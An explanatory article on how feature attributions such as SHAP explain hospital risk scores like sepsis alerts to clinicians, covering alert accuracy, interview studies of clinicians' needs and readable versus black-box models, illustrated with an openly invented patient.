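# Explaining electronic-health-record risk predictions to clinicians with feature attributions

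## Risk scores, alerts and factor lists in the hospital record

Hospitals use software to estimate, from a patient's record, how likely the patient is to develop a condition or suffer an outcome within a set time. Common targets are sepsis, sudden deterioration on the ward, readmission and death. Many of these systems show the clinician a risk score with a short list of the items in the record that raised it most, such as a blood result or a fast breathing rate. Developers call the numbers behind this list feature attributions. They hope that a doctor or nurse who can see why a score is high can also judge whether to believe it. Only testing can show whether busy clinicians can do this, and above all whether the list helps them notice wrong predictions.

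Sepsis, a disordered response to infection that damages the body's organs, is the usual example. Hospitals have reason to screen for it automatically because fluids and antibiotics do more good the earlier they start, and because its signs vary from patient to patient.

### From record to score

The electronic health record (EHR) is a digital version of the paper chart. According to *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government guide, it typically holds demographic data, diagnoses and past illnesses, medications, vital signs, test results, progress notes, treatment plans, radiology images and billing information. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides this material into structured data, meaning tables of numbers and codes, and unstructured data, such as text and images. Risk models for ward patients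 mostly use structured data. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) lists vital signs, diagnoses, laboratory results and nursing flowsheets (charts where nurses record repeated observations) as data used in deterioration scores.

The record contains information about the patient's body, such as a temperature, and about what a doctor thought and did, such as an antibiotic order. A model can use both kinds but has no built-in way to distinguish them.

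To build a model, developers take the records of past patients, mark which of them went on to have the outcome, and fit a calculation that separates the two groups. One example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US maker of EHR software. Its first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of inputs. Version 2, from 2022, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that version 2's developers started from 900 candidate variables and kept 66 inputs. The software computes a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 731 hospitals used version 2 by Epic's count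 in August 2025.

Higher scores on this scale indicate higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. In the interviews for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), many clinicians favoured plain wording that gives the chance of a named outcome within a stated number of hours. Patients also receive scores before much is known about them. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to exclude version 2 scores from the first hour of care when no blood count was available, because those scores vary so much.

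COMPOSER, a neural network at the University of California San Diego, estimates every hour the risk that a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. It can return "indeterminate" for a patient too unlike those in its training data. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in two emergency departments.

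### From score to alert

Staff can't watch a score that changes every 15 minutes for every patient, so hospitals pick a threshold, and the record system shows an alert when a score crosses it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked with the older Epic model at two Houston emergency departments. A pop-up interrupted any physician or nurse who opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. Some hospitals vary the response with the level of risk. At Ochsner, a US health system, staff sorted scores into four risk bands and used pop-ups only for the top two, according to *Alert to Action* (2023).

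Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom an alert appears. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are for patients with the condition. Tuttle and colleagues measured both at three Boston-area hospitals while version 2 ran without showing clinicians its output. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point. The table gives their result for 31,951 hospital stays. The two figures marked "about" in the "No sepsis" column follow from the published specificity of 87.6%, the share of stays without sepsis in which the score remained below the threshold.

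| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 (alert) | 650 | about 3,830 | about 4,480 |
| Score stayed below 25 (no alert) | 399 | about 27,070 | about 27,470 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

In the sepsis column, 650 of 1,049 cases had an alert, so sensitivity was 62%. In the alert row, 650 of about 4,480 alerts were for sepsis cases, so PPV was 14.5%. There were about six false alerts for every true one.

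That ratio comes more from the rarity of sepsis than from a bad model. Only 3.3% of these stays involved sepsis, so even a small error rate among the other 96.7% produces more false alerts than true ones. A Mayo Clinic model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will need admission has a lower specificity, 78%, but a PPV of 63%, because about a third of all visits end in admission (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026, *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*).

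PPV also depends on the unit scored, the time window and the definition of sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues scored each prediction separately, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. In Houston the same 7,183 alerts had a PPV of 7.6% if sepsis had to occur within six hours, and 31.4% if it could occur at any point in the stay. The larger figure overstates the alerts' value as warnings, since in half of those true cases the alert came after the sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that precision, another name for PPV, varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

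Wong and colleagues found that the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely among four US health systems, all of which had tuned version 2 to their own past patients. The threshold was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory, so a patient scoring 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. PPV at these thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%, which means an alert is probably false before the clinician considers anything else.

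### The list beside the score

An invented patient will make the rest concrete. Mrs Hale is 68 and on a surgical ward the day after a bowel operation. She, her hospital and its model are fictions, though the values are ordinary ones. Her sepsis score has risen to 41 against a threshold of 25, and the alert shows her nurse three factors:

- Lactate 2.6 mmol/L
- Respiratory rate 24 per minute
- Intravenous antibiotic in the last 24 hours

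Lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen, and for other reasons. Boussina and colleagues report a median of 2.4 at the onset of sepsis, so a value of 2.6 is not reassuring, but it is not unusually high for a patient developing sepsis.

This is a factor list, which shows the few top-ranked model inputs for this patient at this moment. The ranking comes from attributions, and an attribution always involves a comparison. In the widely used SHAP method, as Brown and colleagues explain, the value is the amount by which one input shifted this patient's prediction relative to the model's average prediction. The comparison can also be with a single reference individual, as in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026). Suppose the average score at Mrs Hale's hospital is 5. Lactate might account for 13 of the 36 points that separate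 her from that average, breathing rate for 9, the antibiotic for 8, and the inputs not shown on the screen for the remaining 6.

So the nurse may conclude that these three inputs moved this model's score relative to this reference, but not that any of them is making Mrs Hale ill. For example, the surgeons gave her the antibiotic to prevent a wound infection. In the hospital's past data, patients on intravenous antibiotics had sepsis more often than others because doctors give antibiotics to people they suspect of infection, and the model learned that pattern. Stopping the drug might well lower her score at the next update, but it would not lower her risk of sepsis and might raise it.

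*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) describes a method that selected three laboratory results to accompany each alert about a rising risk of death in intensive care. Without adjustment, one of its techniques treated a high oxygen level as a sign of danger, because patients on ventilators have high oxygen levels and are very sick. The extra oxygen had not harmed anyone in the example. Similar but milder doubts apply to lactate and breathing rate. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a systematic review of sepsis models in intensive care, warns that a variable such as lactate may reflect severity, response to treatment or doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment, and that a high importance ranking does not show which.

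### One patient, or the whole model

People use "explanation" to mean a description of either one prediction or an entire model. *Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Hospitals* (2021) uses "feature importance" for how useful an input is to the model across all patients, and "feature attribution" for how one patient's prediction is divided among the inputs. In the Mayo Clinic model, the nurse's triage category ranked highest overall and age ranked only moderately, but age could easily rank highest for a 95-year-old with unremarkable vital signs.

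The difference matters at the bedside because much of what is called explainability describes the model as a whole. The intensive-care review counted 64 studies that offered some explanation, and most of those explanations described the model's general behaviour. Epic wrote in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* that users of its sepsis model can hover to see which parameters it takes into account. Knowing that a model uses lactate is of little help to Mrs Hale's nurse, who needs to know whether lactate raised this score.

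Explanations also differ in where they come from. Gambetti and colleagues call a model intrinsically interpretable when a person can trace its working directly, as with a short decision tree or a sum of weighted inputs. In a points-based score, the arithmetic is the explanation. Post hoc methods, such as SHAP, explain a model after training without changing it. Boosted-tree models and neural networks are too complex to follow (black boxes), so their explanations come from a separate calculation, which can mislead even when the prediction is right.

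### What clinicians might do with it

Developers and researchers have claimed four uses for a factor list.

A factor list may help clinicians accept a correct alert. A nurse with many patients may dismiss a bare number, but a list that points to a new lactate result gives her something to check. Nurses in San Diego saw the model's top reasons in the alert and chose one of three replies: no infection suspected, treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. More than half of the replies were that the nurse would notify the doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues report that in-hospital sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than the trend before the launch would have predicted. Their before-and-after design cannot separate the alert's effect from that of other changes in the departments. It also cannot show what the list contributed, because every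 alert included one.

The safety case for attributions depends on clinicians using them to reject wrong alerts. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) holds that attributions may help clinicians judge whether a model is responding to plausible physiology or to an artifact. A temperature of 14 °C at the top of a list would be easy to recognize as an artifact. Mrs Hale's antibiotic is harder, because the nurse has to know that it was preventive and then work out that the model did not account for this.

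Explanations might also help clinicians choose a treatment. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (2022) compares two patients. Breathing rate and oxygen saturation drove the alert for one, and blood pressure and temperature drove it for the other. The paper infers that the first was heading for respiratory failure and the second for something like sepsis. This is medically reasonable, but it treats the inputs that moved a score as a diagnosis, and a doctor could have drawn the same inference from the vital signs without the model. The intensive-care review found few studies that showed how explanations would change what clinicians do.

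The last claimed use of factor lists is to help clinicians explain a risk score to other people. A nurse in San Diego who chose to notify the doctor could open a secure chat from inside the alert, and three named reasons make a better opening message than "the computer flagged her". Families may understand such reasons differently. If a doctor tells Mrs Hale's daughter that the score is high because of her mother's lactate, most people would think the doctor had named a cause.

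Over-reliance means following a wrong prediction. Suppose Mrs Hale has no infection, but the factor list looks clinical enough that the team starts a course of strong antibiotics and fluids she does not need. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct prediction. If she does have an infection, the nurse might notice the preventive antibiotic, dismiss the alert as a quirk of the model and click "no infection suspected". In San Diego that reply silenced the alert for eight hours. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a study from Queensland, showed clinicians accurate predictions of deterioration with explanations of varying correctness, in part to make sure that a flawed explanation would not lead them to reject a correct prediction.

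The San Diego replies suggest that over-reliance is hard for an outside observer to measure. Earlier work had put the model's PPV at 20.1% at the threshold in use. If that held in the live system, well over half of the alerts nurses escalated concerned patients without sepsis, even if they escalated every true alert. That need not be a failure, because asking a doctor to look is an easy and sensible response to a one-in-five chance of a lethal illness. Any mistake would come later, when somebody treats a patient who doesn't have sepsis. Boussina and colleagues did not study what happened to the patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

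A factor list helps with any of this only if it tends to look different when the prediction is wrong. Pain after surgery can speed up breathing, and the operation itself can raise lactate, so two of Mrs Hale's three factors could be listed whether she had sepsis or was only recovering from surgery.

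## Finding out what clinicians need from an explanation

Before building a factor list, a hospital can ask its nurses and doctors what they would do with one. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto this question. They knew of no earlier study that had done so for machine-learning models. Six of the clinicians worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half were in residency.

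The clinicians had no working model to look at. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm warning that a patient would have a cardiac arrest within minutes, when they had not suspected one. The emergency clinicians imagined a triage system that ranked a well-looking patient as high risk. In both scenarios, the clinician and the model initially disagree, which is when a list of factors matters most.

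Clinicians repeatedly asked to see the variables behind the score. They wanted to compare these with their own judgement before deciding whether to return to the bedside, order a test or treat. A junior intensive care doctor said they would give a bare number less weight in a decision than one they understood. Clinicians also wanted to know how certain the model was, how the patient had changed, and when the model performs poorly, though they did not expect it to be perfect.

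The clinicians also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This use differs from checking the model, because a list of factors can help a doctor defend a decision whether or not it is right. One senior clinician remarked that people assume someone has already worked out whatever appears on a computer. A user who assumes this is unlikely to read the factors critically.

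Clinicians also described explanations they did not want. Examples of similar past patients might help with a puzzling diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where staff have no time to study them and two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. Tonekaboni and colleagues came to the same view of counterfactual explanations, which give a small change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. An alert about a patient already on the way to surgery would be no use, and neither would listing "age" as a factor if staff would do the same for a patient of any age.

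The example of age shows a weakness in judging explanations only by whether they lead to action. Suppose Mrs Hale's score were high mainly because she is 68. Her nurse could do nothing about that, but she would learn that today's observations had contributed little to the score, which might be a good reason to doubt the alert.

### Bar charts, what-ifs and rules

Later researchers compared different kinds of explanation. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians’ Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands from fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. Using a toy example, they showed a bar chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation and a model made of short weighted rules. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Their prototype used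 seven blood values to predict decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. They compared SHAP, counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that gives a short rule under which the model reaches its prediction.

Both groups preferred the attributions, which fits what the Toronto clinicians had asked for. Twelve of the 15 German participants ranked SHAP first. They liked being able to read coloured bars quickly.

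Clinicians could like the chart without understanding it. Seven of the 15 participants made remarks that the researchers classed as confusion about the method, such as "I don't know what a SHAP value is," from a cardiologist with 25 years of experience. A short explanation cleared up the confusion, and most participants then called the chart intuitive. Haas and colleagues conclude that clinicians need a practical rather than technical understanding of the method. But a practical understanding can still be mistaken. One cardiologist said he would factor the chart into medication dosing and look into problems such as anaemia. Anaemia may well deserve a look, but because of the patient's haemoglobin, not the chart, and the length of a bar doesn't show what a drug would do.

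The Dutch clinicians were more suspicious. They found the bar chart easy, and some distrusted it for that reason, since a few bars cannot capture a difficult case with many interacting causes. One called it "not believable". Röber and colleagues see a risk that experienced users may dismiss a list that looks too simple, and that others may accept it because it agrees with what they already thought.

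Ten participants in the German interviews described such agreement, saying the SHAP chart matched their clinical sense. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to come top, and it did. This is reassuring about the model in general but is little help in judging a single prediction, because an expected factor such as Mrs Hale's lactate can also top the list when the alert is false.

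Counterfactuals did somewhat better than in the 2019 Toronto study, probably because cardiologists reviewing patients who live at home have more time than doctors facing an imminent cardiac arrest. The counterfactuals were still slow to read, and six of the German participants mistook three alternative scenarios for one patient's values over time. Several warned that the scenarios could mislead. One scenario included a sodium level that a cardiologist called "incompatible with life", and another might have prompted someone to give a transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin. Yet six participants thought the scenarios could help them reason about treatment, and eight wanted to combine types of explanation, often with the SHAP chart on top and the counterfactuals a click away.

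### Trends, context, limits and brevity

Two more studies help show which requests recur. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals who worked with Q-ADDS, a live deterioration score. Q-ADDS converts one set of vital signs into points and specifies how staff should respond. It generated about 150,000 alerts at the larger hospital in 2019. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, ran three focus groups with 21 nurses and physicians from a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. The groups critiqued five mock-ups of a SHAP display for a model that predicts death in hospital.

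Clinicians in four of the five studies asked for trends. A registrar in Brisbane called the trend the biggest thing in the data, because some patients' observations are always abnormal and only a new change is worrying. A German cardiologist said he learned little from a risk of 83%, but would call the patient at once if he knew the risk had risen tenfold. The Pittsburgh clinicians wanted to see the history of the risk itself, because a child whose risk had been high for days might concern them less than one whose risk was lower but had just gone up.

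Mrs Hale's alert shows lactate at 2.6. If it was 3.9 six hours ago, she is probably recovering from her operation, but if it was 1.1, something new may be happening. The factor list looks the same in both cases. Feature attributions usually compare a patient with the average patient, whereas the clinicians in effect wanted a comparison with the same patient some hours earlier.

Clinicians also asked for context to help them interpret the values. One of the German nurses said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. The Pittsburgh groups wanted the baseline risk displayed prominently, since a predicted risk of 40% means more when the usual risk is 2%. They also wanted to see treatments, and gave the example of a high predicted risk of death that came from a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness. If staff had sedated and paralysed the child,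 the low score was expected and the prediction was less worrying.

That example is the closest any of these clinicians came to describing how they would catch a confounded prediction, and it depends on knowing what care the child had received. The factor list points to the coma score, but only someone who knows about the sedation can recognize that it may explain the score. Barda and colleagues left treatments out of their final design because they assumed that staff would find them elsewhere in the electronic record. That assumption is reasonable for an intensive care nurse with one or two patients, but less so for a doctor covering several wards at night.

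A junior doctor in Brisbane wanted to change the criteria for a value that did not concern him and see the new score. Mrs Hale's nurse could use such a function to discount the antibiotic and see whether the rest of the evidence still took the score past 25. The clinician would be choosing the counterfactual for a clinical reason, which may be why the idea appealed when ready-made counterfactuals often did not.

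Clinicians ask about a model's limits in several ways. In about half of the Dutch interviews, the clinician asked, unprompted, about the data behind the model, such as the sample size, and how the developers had validated it. The Toronto clinicians wanted to know when the model lacked part of the patient's history. The Brisbane staff wanted to see which variables the score included and how much each one counted. Q-ADDS is a simple points system and its users had received training, but nurses complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores. Even a simple calculation evidently has to be shown to the people who use it.

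Not everyone wants this much. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review of health professionals' views, found two studies whose participants cared about understanding the output and had no interest in the model. The two positions are compatible if "understanding the model" can mean either knowing how the algorithm works or knowing what information it lacks. A nurse can be indifferent to how boosted trees work and still need to know that the model has no information about why a patient is on antibiotics.

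An explanation has to meet these needs in very little space. The Pittsburgh clinicians preferred displays that grouped related inputs, so that one line for blood pressure replaced several. A German cardiologist complained that the table of counterfactuals was no help to a physician with many patients to see. But the shortest explanation in any of these studies, the Anchors rule with two laboratory values, did worst. Ten of the 15 participants found it too simple to be of much use, and one said, "I already knew that." Most of the participants who discussed the conflict between brevity and detail wanted a quick overview first, with the detail available on request.

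### Who is asking, and for which decision

In Pittsburgh, physicians and nurses wanted different things from the same model. Physicians hoped it would help them rank patients and assess their condition. Nurses wanted to be told about important changes and given information that would help them intervene or justify asking a physician to come. Nurses tended to choose simple, fixed displays arranged by type of assessment, whereas physicians preferred displays they could explore.

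Doctors and nurses in Brisbane were similarly split. Doctors found the points arbitrary and preferred the probability of a named event. Nurses cared less about probabilities and more about what they should do at each score. Blythe and colleagues suggest that this reflects the division of labour, in which nurses receive alerts and doctors respond to them. Both professions in Pittsburgh preferred percentages, but they were choosing between percentages and odds, so their preference doesn't show whether nurses want a number at all.

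In Mrs Hale's case, the nurse has to decide whether to call the surgical team, and the doctor who answers has to decide whether to take blood cultures and start treatment. The listed factors may be enough for the nurse's call, but the doctor needs to know what else could have caused those factors.

Clinicians' needs also vary with experience. Clinicians in Brisbane said that prediction models would have been most useful to them at the start of their careers, and junior staff liked having a score to support a call to a senior colleague. Senior nurses, however, described staff who suspected that a patient was deteriorating but did nothing because the score had not reached the threshold. Participants in the scoping review and in the Dutch interviews also feared that less experienced clinicians would follow a system without question. If they are right, the clinicians who most want a system's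 help are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. None of these studies measured this, so the evidence so far is clinicians' opinions of their colleagues.

The decision also affects what is safe to show and when. A nurse educator in Brisbane had watched colleagues become fixed on sepsis when the real problem was different and more obvious. Blythe and colleagues therefore advise against suggesting diagnoses before clinicians have examined the patient. It is hard to see how a sepsis alert could follow this advice, since it names the diagnosis. A list of factors that reads like evidence for sepsis could make this fixation worse.

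### What the interviews cannot settle

Between them, the five studies heard from 72 people.

| Study | Participants | What they were responding to |
|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 10 intensive care and emergency clinicians, Toronto | An imagined alarm or triage score |
| Barda and colleagues | 21 children's intensive care nurses and physicians, Pittsburgh | Five mock-ups of a SHAP display |
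| Blythe and colleagues | 8 nurses and 7 doctors, Brisbane | A points score in daily use |
| Röber and colleagues | 11 clinicians from several fields, Netherlands | A toy example with three explanations |
| Haas and colleagues | 12 cardiologists, 2 nurses and 1 internist, Germany | One patient case with three explanations |

Only the Brisbane clinicians described a tool they had used on real patients, and it did not offer SHAP-style attributions. The others were predicting their own behaviour. Most were also easy to recruit for reasons that could make their views unrepresentative. The Toronto participants already knew about clinical machine learning, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong views on the subject were more likely to accept an interview. Several of the teams stopped once new interviews produced no new themes. This is a fair way to check whether they had heard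 the range of opinion among the kind of people they interviewed, but they can't tell from it how common each opinion is on an ordinary ward.

Some of the interview questions encouraged clinicians to say yes. The Toronto guide included questions about whether they would find it helpful to see the measurements that had most influenced the model, and whether this might save time. Few people would say no in an interview, where agreeing commits them to nothing.

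The study materials are a bigger problem if the aim is to learn whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. In the German study, two experienced cardiologists checked the case and its explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews, and each participant saw one example per method. This was sensible for comparing formats, but it means that SHAP's popularity was based on a case chosen to make sense, and no participant had to deal with a plausible list of features attached to a wrong prediction.

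There is also direct evidence that clinicians' ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether they use it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients shown on a screen, sometimes with a model's recommendation and sometimes with a feature-importance explanation as well. How useful a doctor said the explanation was did not correlate with whether it changed the doctor's prescriptions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which studied 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite, physicians' ratings of the explanations also did not correlate with how much attention they paid to them. Both experiments tested treatment advice, not risk alerts, and 19 people are too few to rule out a modest correlation. Still, the results are evidence against choosing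 an explanation method by asking clinicians which they prefer.

Interviews are better at finding what is missing from a display and how people misread it. A few conversations were enough to discover that a cardiologist might read the three scenarios in the counterfactual table as a time series, which nobody designing the table would have guessed.

### Eliciting needs before building

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of AI support for sepsis decisions, is a good model for the early steps. The researchers joined intensive care rounds, in which a team typically reviewed five to ten patients in about two hours. They then interviewed clinicians for 10 to 20 minutes about that day's hardest cases before showing anyone the planned AI-based information. Barda and colleagues suggest useful questions about who will use the explanation, when, where and why. The answers should determine what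 it contains and how it looks. A hospital could combine these approaches and include wrong predictions, which the interview studies mostly lacked.

1. Name one decision and the person who makes it, such as a ward nurse deciding whether to call the surgical doctor. Treat the doctor's decision as a separate case.
2. Watch that person at work, including at night, and note what they open in the record after an alert and how long they spend on it.
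3. Ask about recent alerts while memories are fresh. For a false one, ask what gave it away and where that information was.
4. Recruit some people who have no interest in AI, and some who qualified recently.
5. Make mock-ups from real past alerts, and include false and confounded ones without saying which they are. Ask each person to decide what to do, and then to say in their own words what every line of the list means. Leave the question of whether they like it until last.
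6. Turn each request into something a later test can check. "Show trends" might become "the nurse can tell within ten seconds whether the lactate is rising".

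## Choosing between a readable score and a black-box model with attributions

Once a hospital knows which decision its score should support, it has to choose between a model that clinicians can follow directly and a black-box model with SHAP attributions.

### Four kinds of model

Points scores are the simplest option. One example is NEWS2, the second version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, which is set out in the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). A nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Each value falls into a band worth 0 to 3 points, supplemental oxygen adds 2, and the nurse adds up the points to get a total between 0 and 20. NHS England requires acute hospitals and ambulance services to use NEWS2, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early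 Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. The experts who chose its inputs left out age, frailty and laboratory results, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

An algorithm can also build a points score from data. *AutoScore* (Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that ranks the candidate variables, cuts each one into bands, derives points from a logistic regression and selects the variables to keep. Clinicians can then adjust the cut-offs. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) took a more exact approach with an algorithm called GroupFasterRisk. The algorithm started with 49 variables from intensive care records, and one of the resulting scores uses 15. In that score, being over 80 adds 13 points, being on a ventilator adds 9, and a total of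 67 means a 50% risk of dying in hospital.

GroupFasterRisk searches for the whole-number points that best fit past outcomes, with separate caps on the number of variables and bands. It divides the total by a scaling factor, also learned from the data, before converting it to a risk. This lets whole numbers approximate finer weights, whereas rounding the weights of a logistic regression tends to reduce accuracy. Developers can also require the points for a variable to only rise or only fall as its value increases, so that a worse kidney result can never lower the score.

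A points score changes abruptly at the edge of each band. A generalized additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each input, and the version with pairwise terms adds a small surface for selected pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's risk, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added without the risk going below 0% or above 100%. β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input xᵢ, and fᵢⱼ is the surface for a pair of inputs, usually drawn as a heat map. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) added the pairs in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* because models with only single curves were significantly less accurate than more complex ones. A patient's contributions are the heights of the curves at that patient's values. These contributions are exact, as *Pushing the Boundaries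 of Interpretability* (2025) notes of the Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used model of this kind from Microsoft.

In a boosted-tree model, each new decision tree predicts the errors left by the earlier trees, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) explains, and the final score combines all the trees. A single tree can split on lactate, then on age, then on an antibiotic order, so the effect of lactate depends on the rest of the record and no single curve describes it. Neural networks mix their inputs even more thoroughly. For both kinds of model, SHAP reduces these combined effects to one number per input.

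| Model | What the clinician can see | Is it the whole calculation? |
|---|---|---|
| Points score (NEWS2) | Every band and its points | Yes, and a nurse can do it by hand |
| Sparse score learned from data | Every band, its points and a table turning the total into a risk | Yes |
| Additive model with pairs | A curve for each input, a heat map for each pair, and the patient's place on each | Yes, if the display includes every term |
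| Boosted trees or neural network with SHAP | One number per input, usually only for the top few | No |

### The same patient scored twice

Suppose Mrs Hale's hospital calculates NEWS2 and also has an additive model for sepsis. The additive model and its numbers are invented. Her breathing rate and lactate are the same as before, and the table adds the rest of her observations.

| Input | Mrs Hale | NEWS2 points | Additive model (log-odds) |
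|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0 | −3.4 |
| Breathing rate | 24 per minute | 2 | +0.6 |
| Oxygen saturation, breathing air | 95% | 1 | +0.1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 1 | +0.2 |
| Pulse | 104 per minute | 1 | +0.3 |
| Temperature | 37.9 °C | 0 | +0.1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | 0.0 |
| Lactate | 2.6 mmol/L | Not used | +0.7 |
| Intravenous antibiotic | Yes | Not used | +0.8 |
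| Lactate paired with day after surgery | 2.6, day 1 | Not used | −0.4 |
| **Total** | | **5** | **−1.0** |

NEWS2 measures how unwell a patient is from any cause, while the additive model estimates the risk of sepsis. A NEWS2 total of 5 is a common threshold for action. *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI* cites a study in which this threshold caught 72% of serious events in the following 24 hours, and staff had to assess about eight patients for each one who had such an event. The additive model's starting value of −3.4 corresponds to a risk of about 3%, and a total of −1.0 corresponds to 1 / (1 + e^1.0), or 27%. The last term lowers the estimate because, in this invented hospital, a raised lactate on the day after an operation is less often due to sepsis.

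Mrs Hale's nurse knows that the antibiotic was preventive, so she can cross out its 0.8, which leaves −1.8, or a risk of 14%. NEWS2 doesn't include antibiotics, but it also leaves out her lactate. Treatment can still affect a NEWS2 score. If staff had put Mrs Hale on oxygen, her total would be 7, and the nurse could see that the oxygen had added 2 points.

The same subtraction is unsafe with the black-box model behind her original alert. SHAP attributed 8 of her 41 points to the antibiotic, but removing it from the record might not bring the score to 33. The trees may combine the antibiotic with lactate, and the 8 is an average over many such combinations.

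### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against building a complex model and explaining it afterwards. She argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

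Her argument depends on simple models predicting as well as complex ones. She holds that they often do when the data are tables of meaningful quantities and have been carefully prepared. In a project she worked on to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

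Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on inputs correlated with race rather than on race itself, so the simpler model could match its scores while using different inputs.

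This objection has less force against SHAP values for boosted trees, because the usual method calculates them from the trees themselves, not from a model that imitates them. Her complaint that explanations leave out too much still applies. She shows an image classifier whose highlighted regions look essentially the same whether they are meant to support "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Mrs Hale's list has the same weakness, because recovery from surgery could also produce much of it.

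For a nurse, the main problem with a black box is that it is hard to combine with information it lacks, such as the reason for Mrs Hale's antibiotic. Rudin also warns that complicated inputs make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Hospital software collects most values automatically, but a wrongly charted breathing rate would be easier to spot on NEWS2's short chart than among 66 or 97 inputs.

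Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stronger one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The usual measure in these comparisons is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

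Two large studies tested predictions of deterioration on the ward, meaning death there or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) tested eCARTv5, a boosted-tree model with 97 inputs, on about 1.8 million past stays at 21 hospitals. Both papers list AgileMD, the company that makes eCART, among their affiliations.

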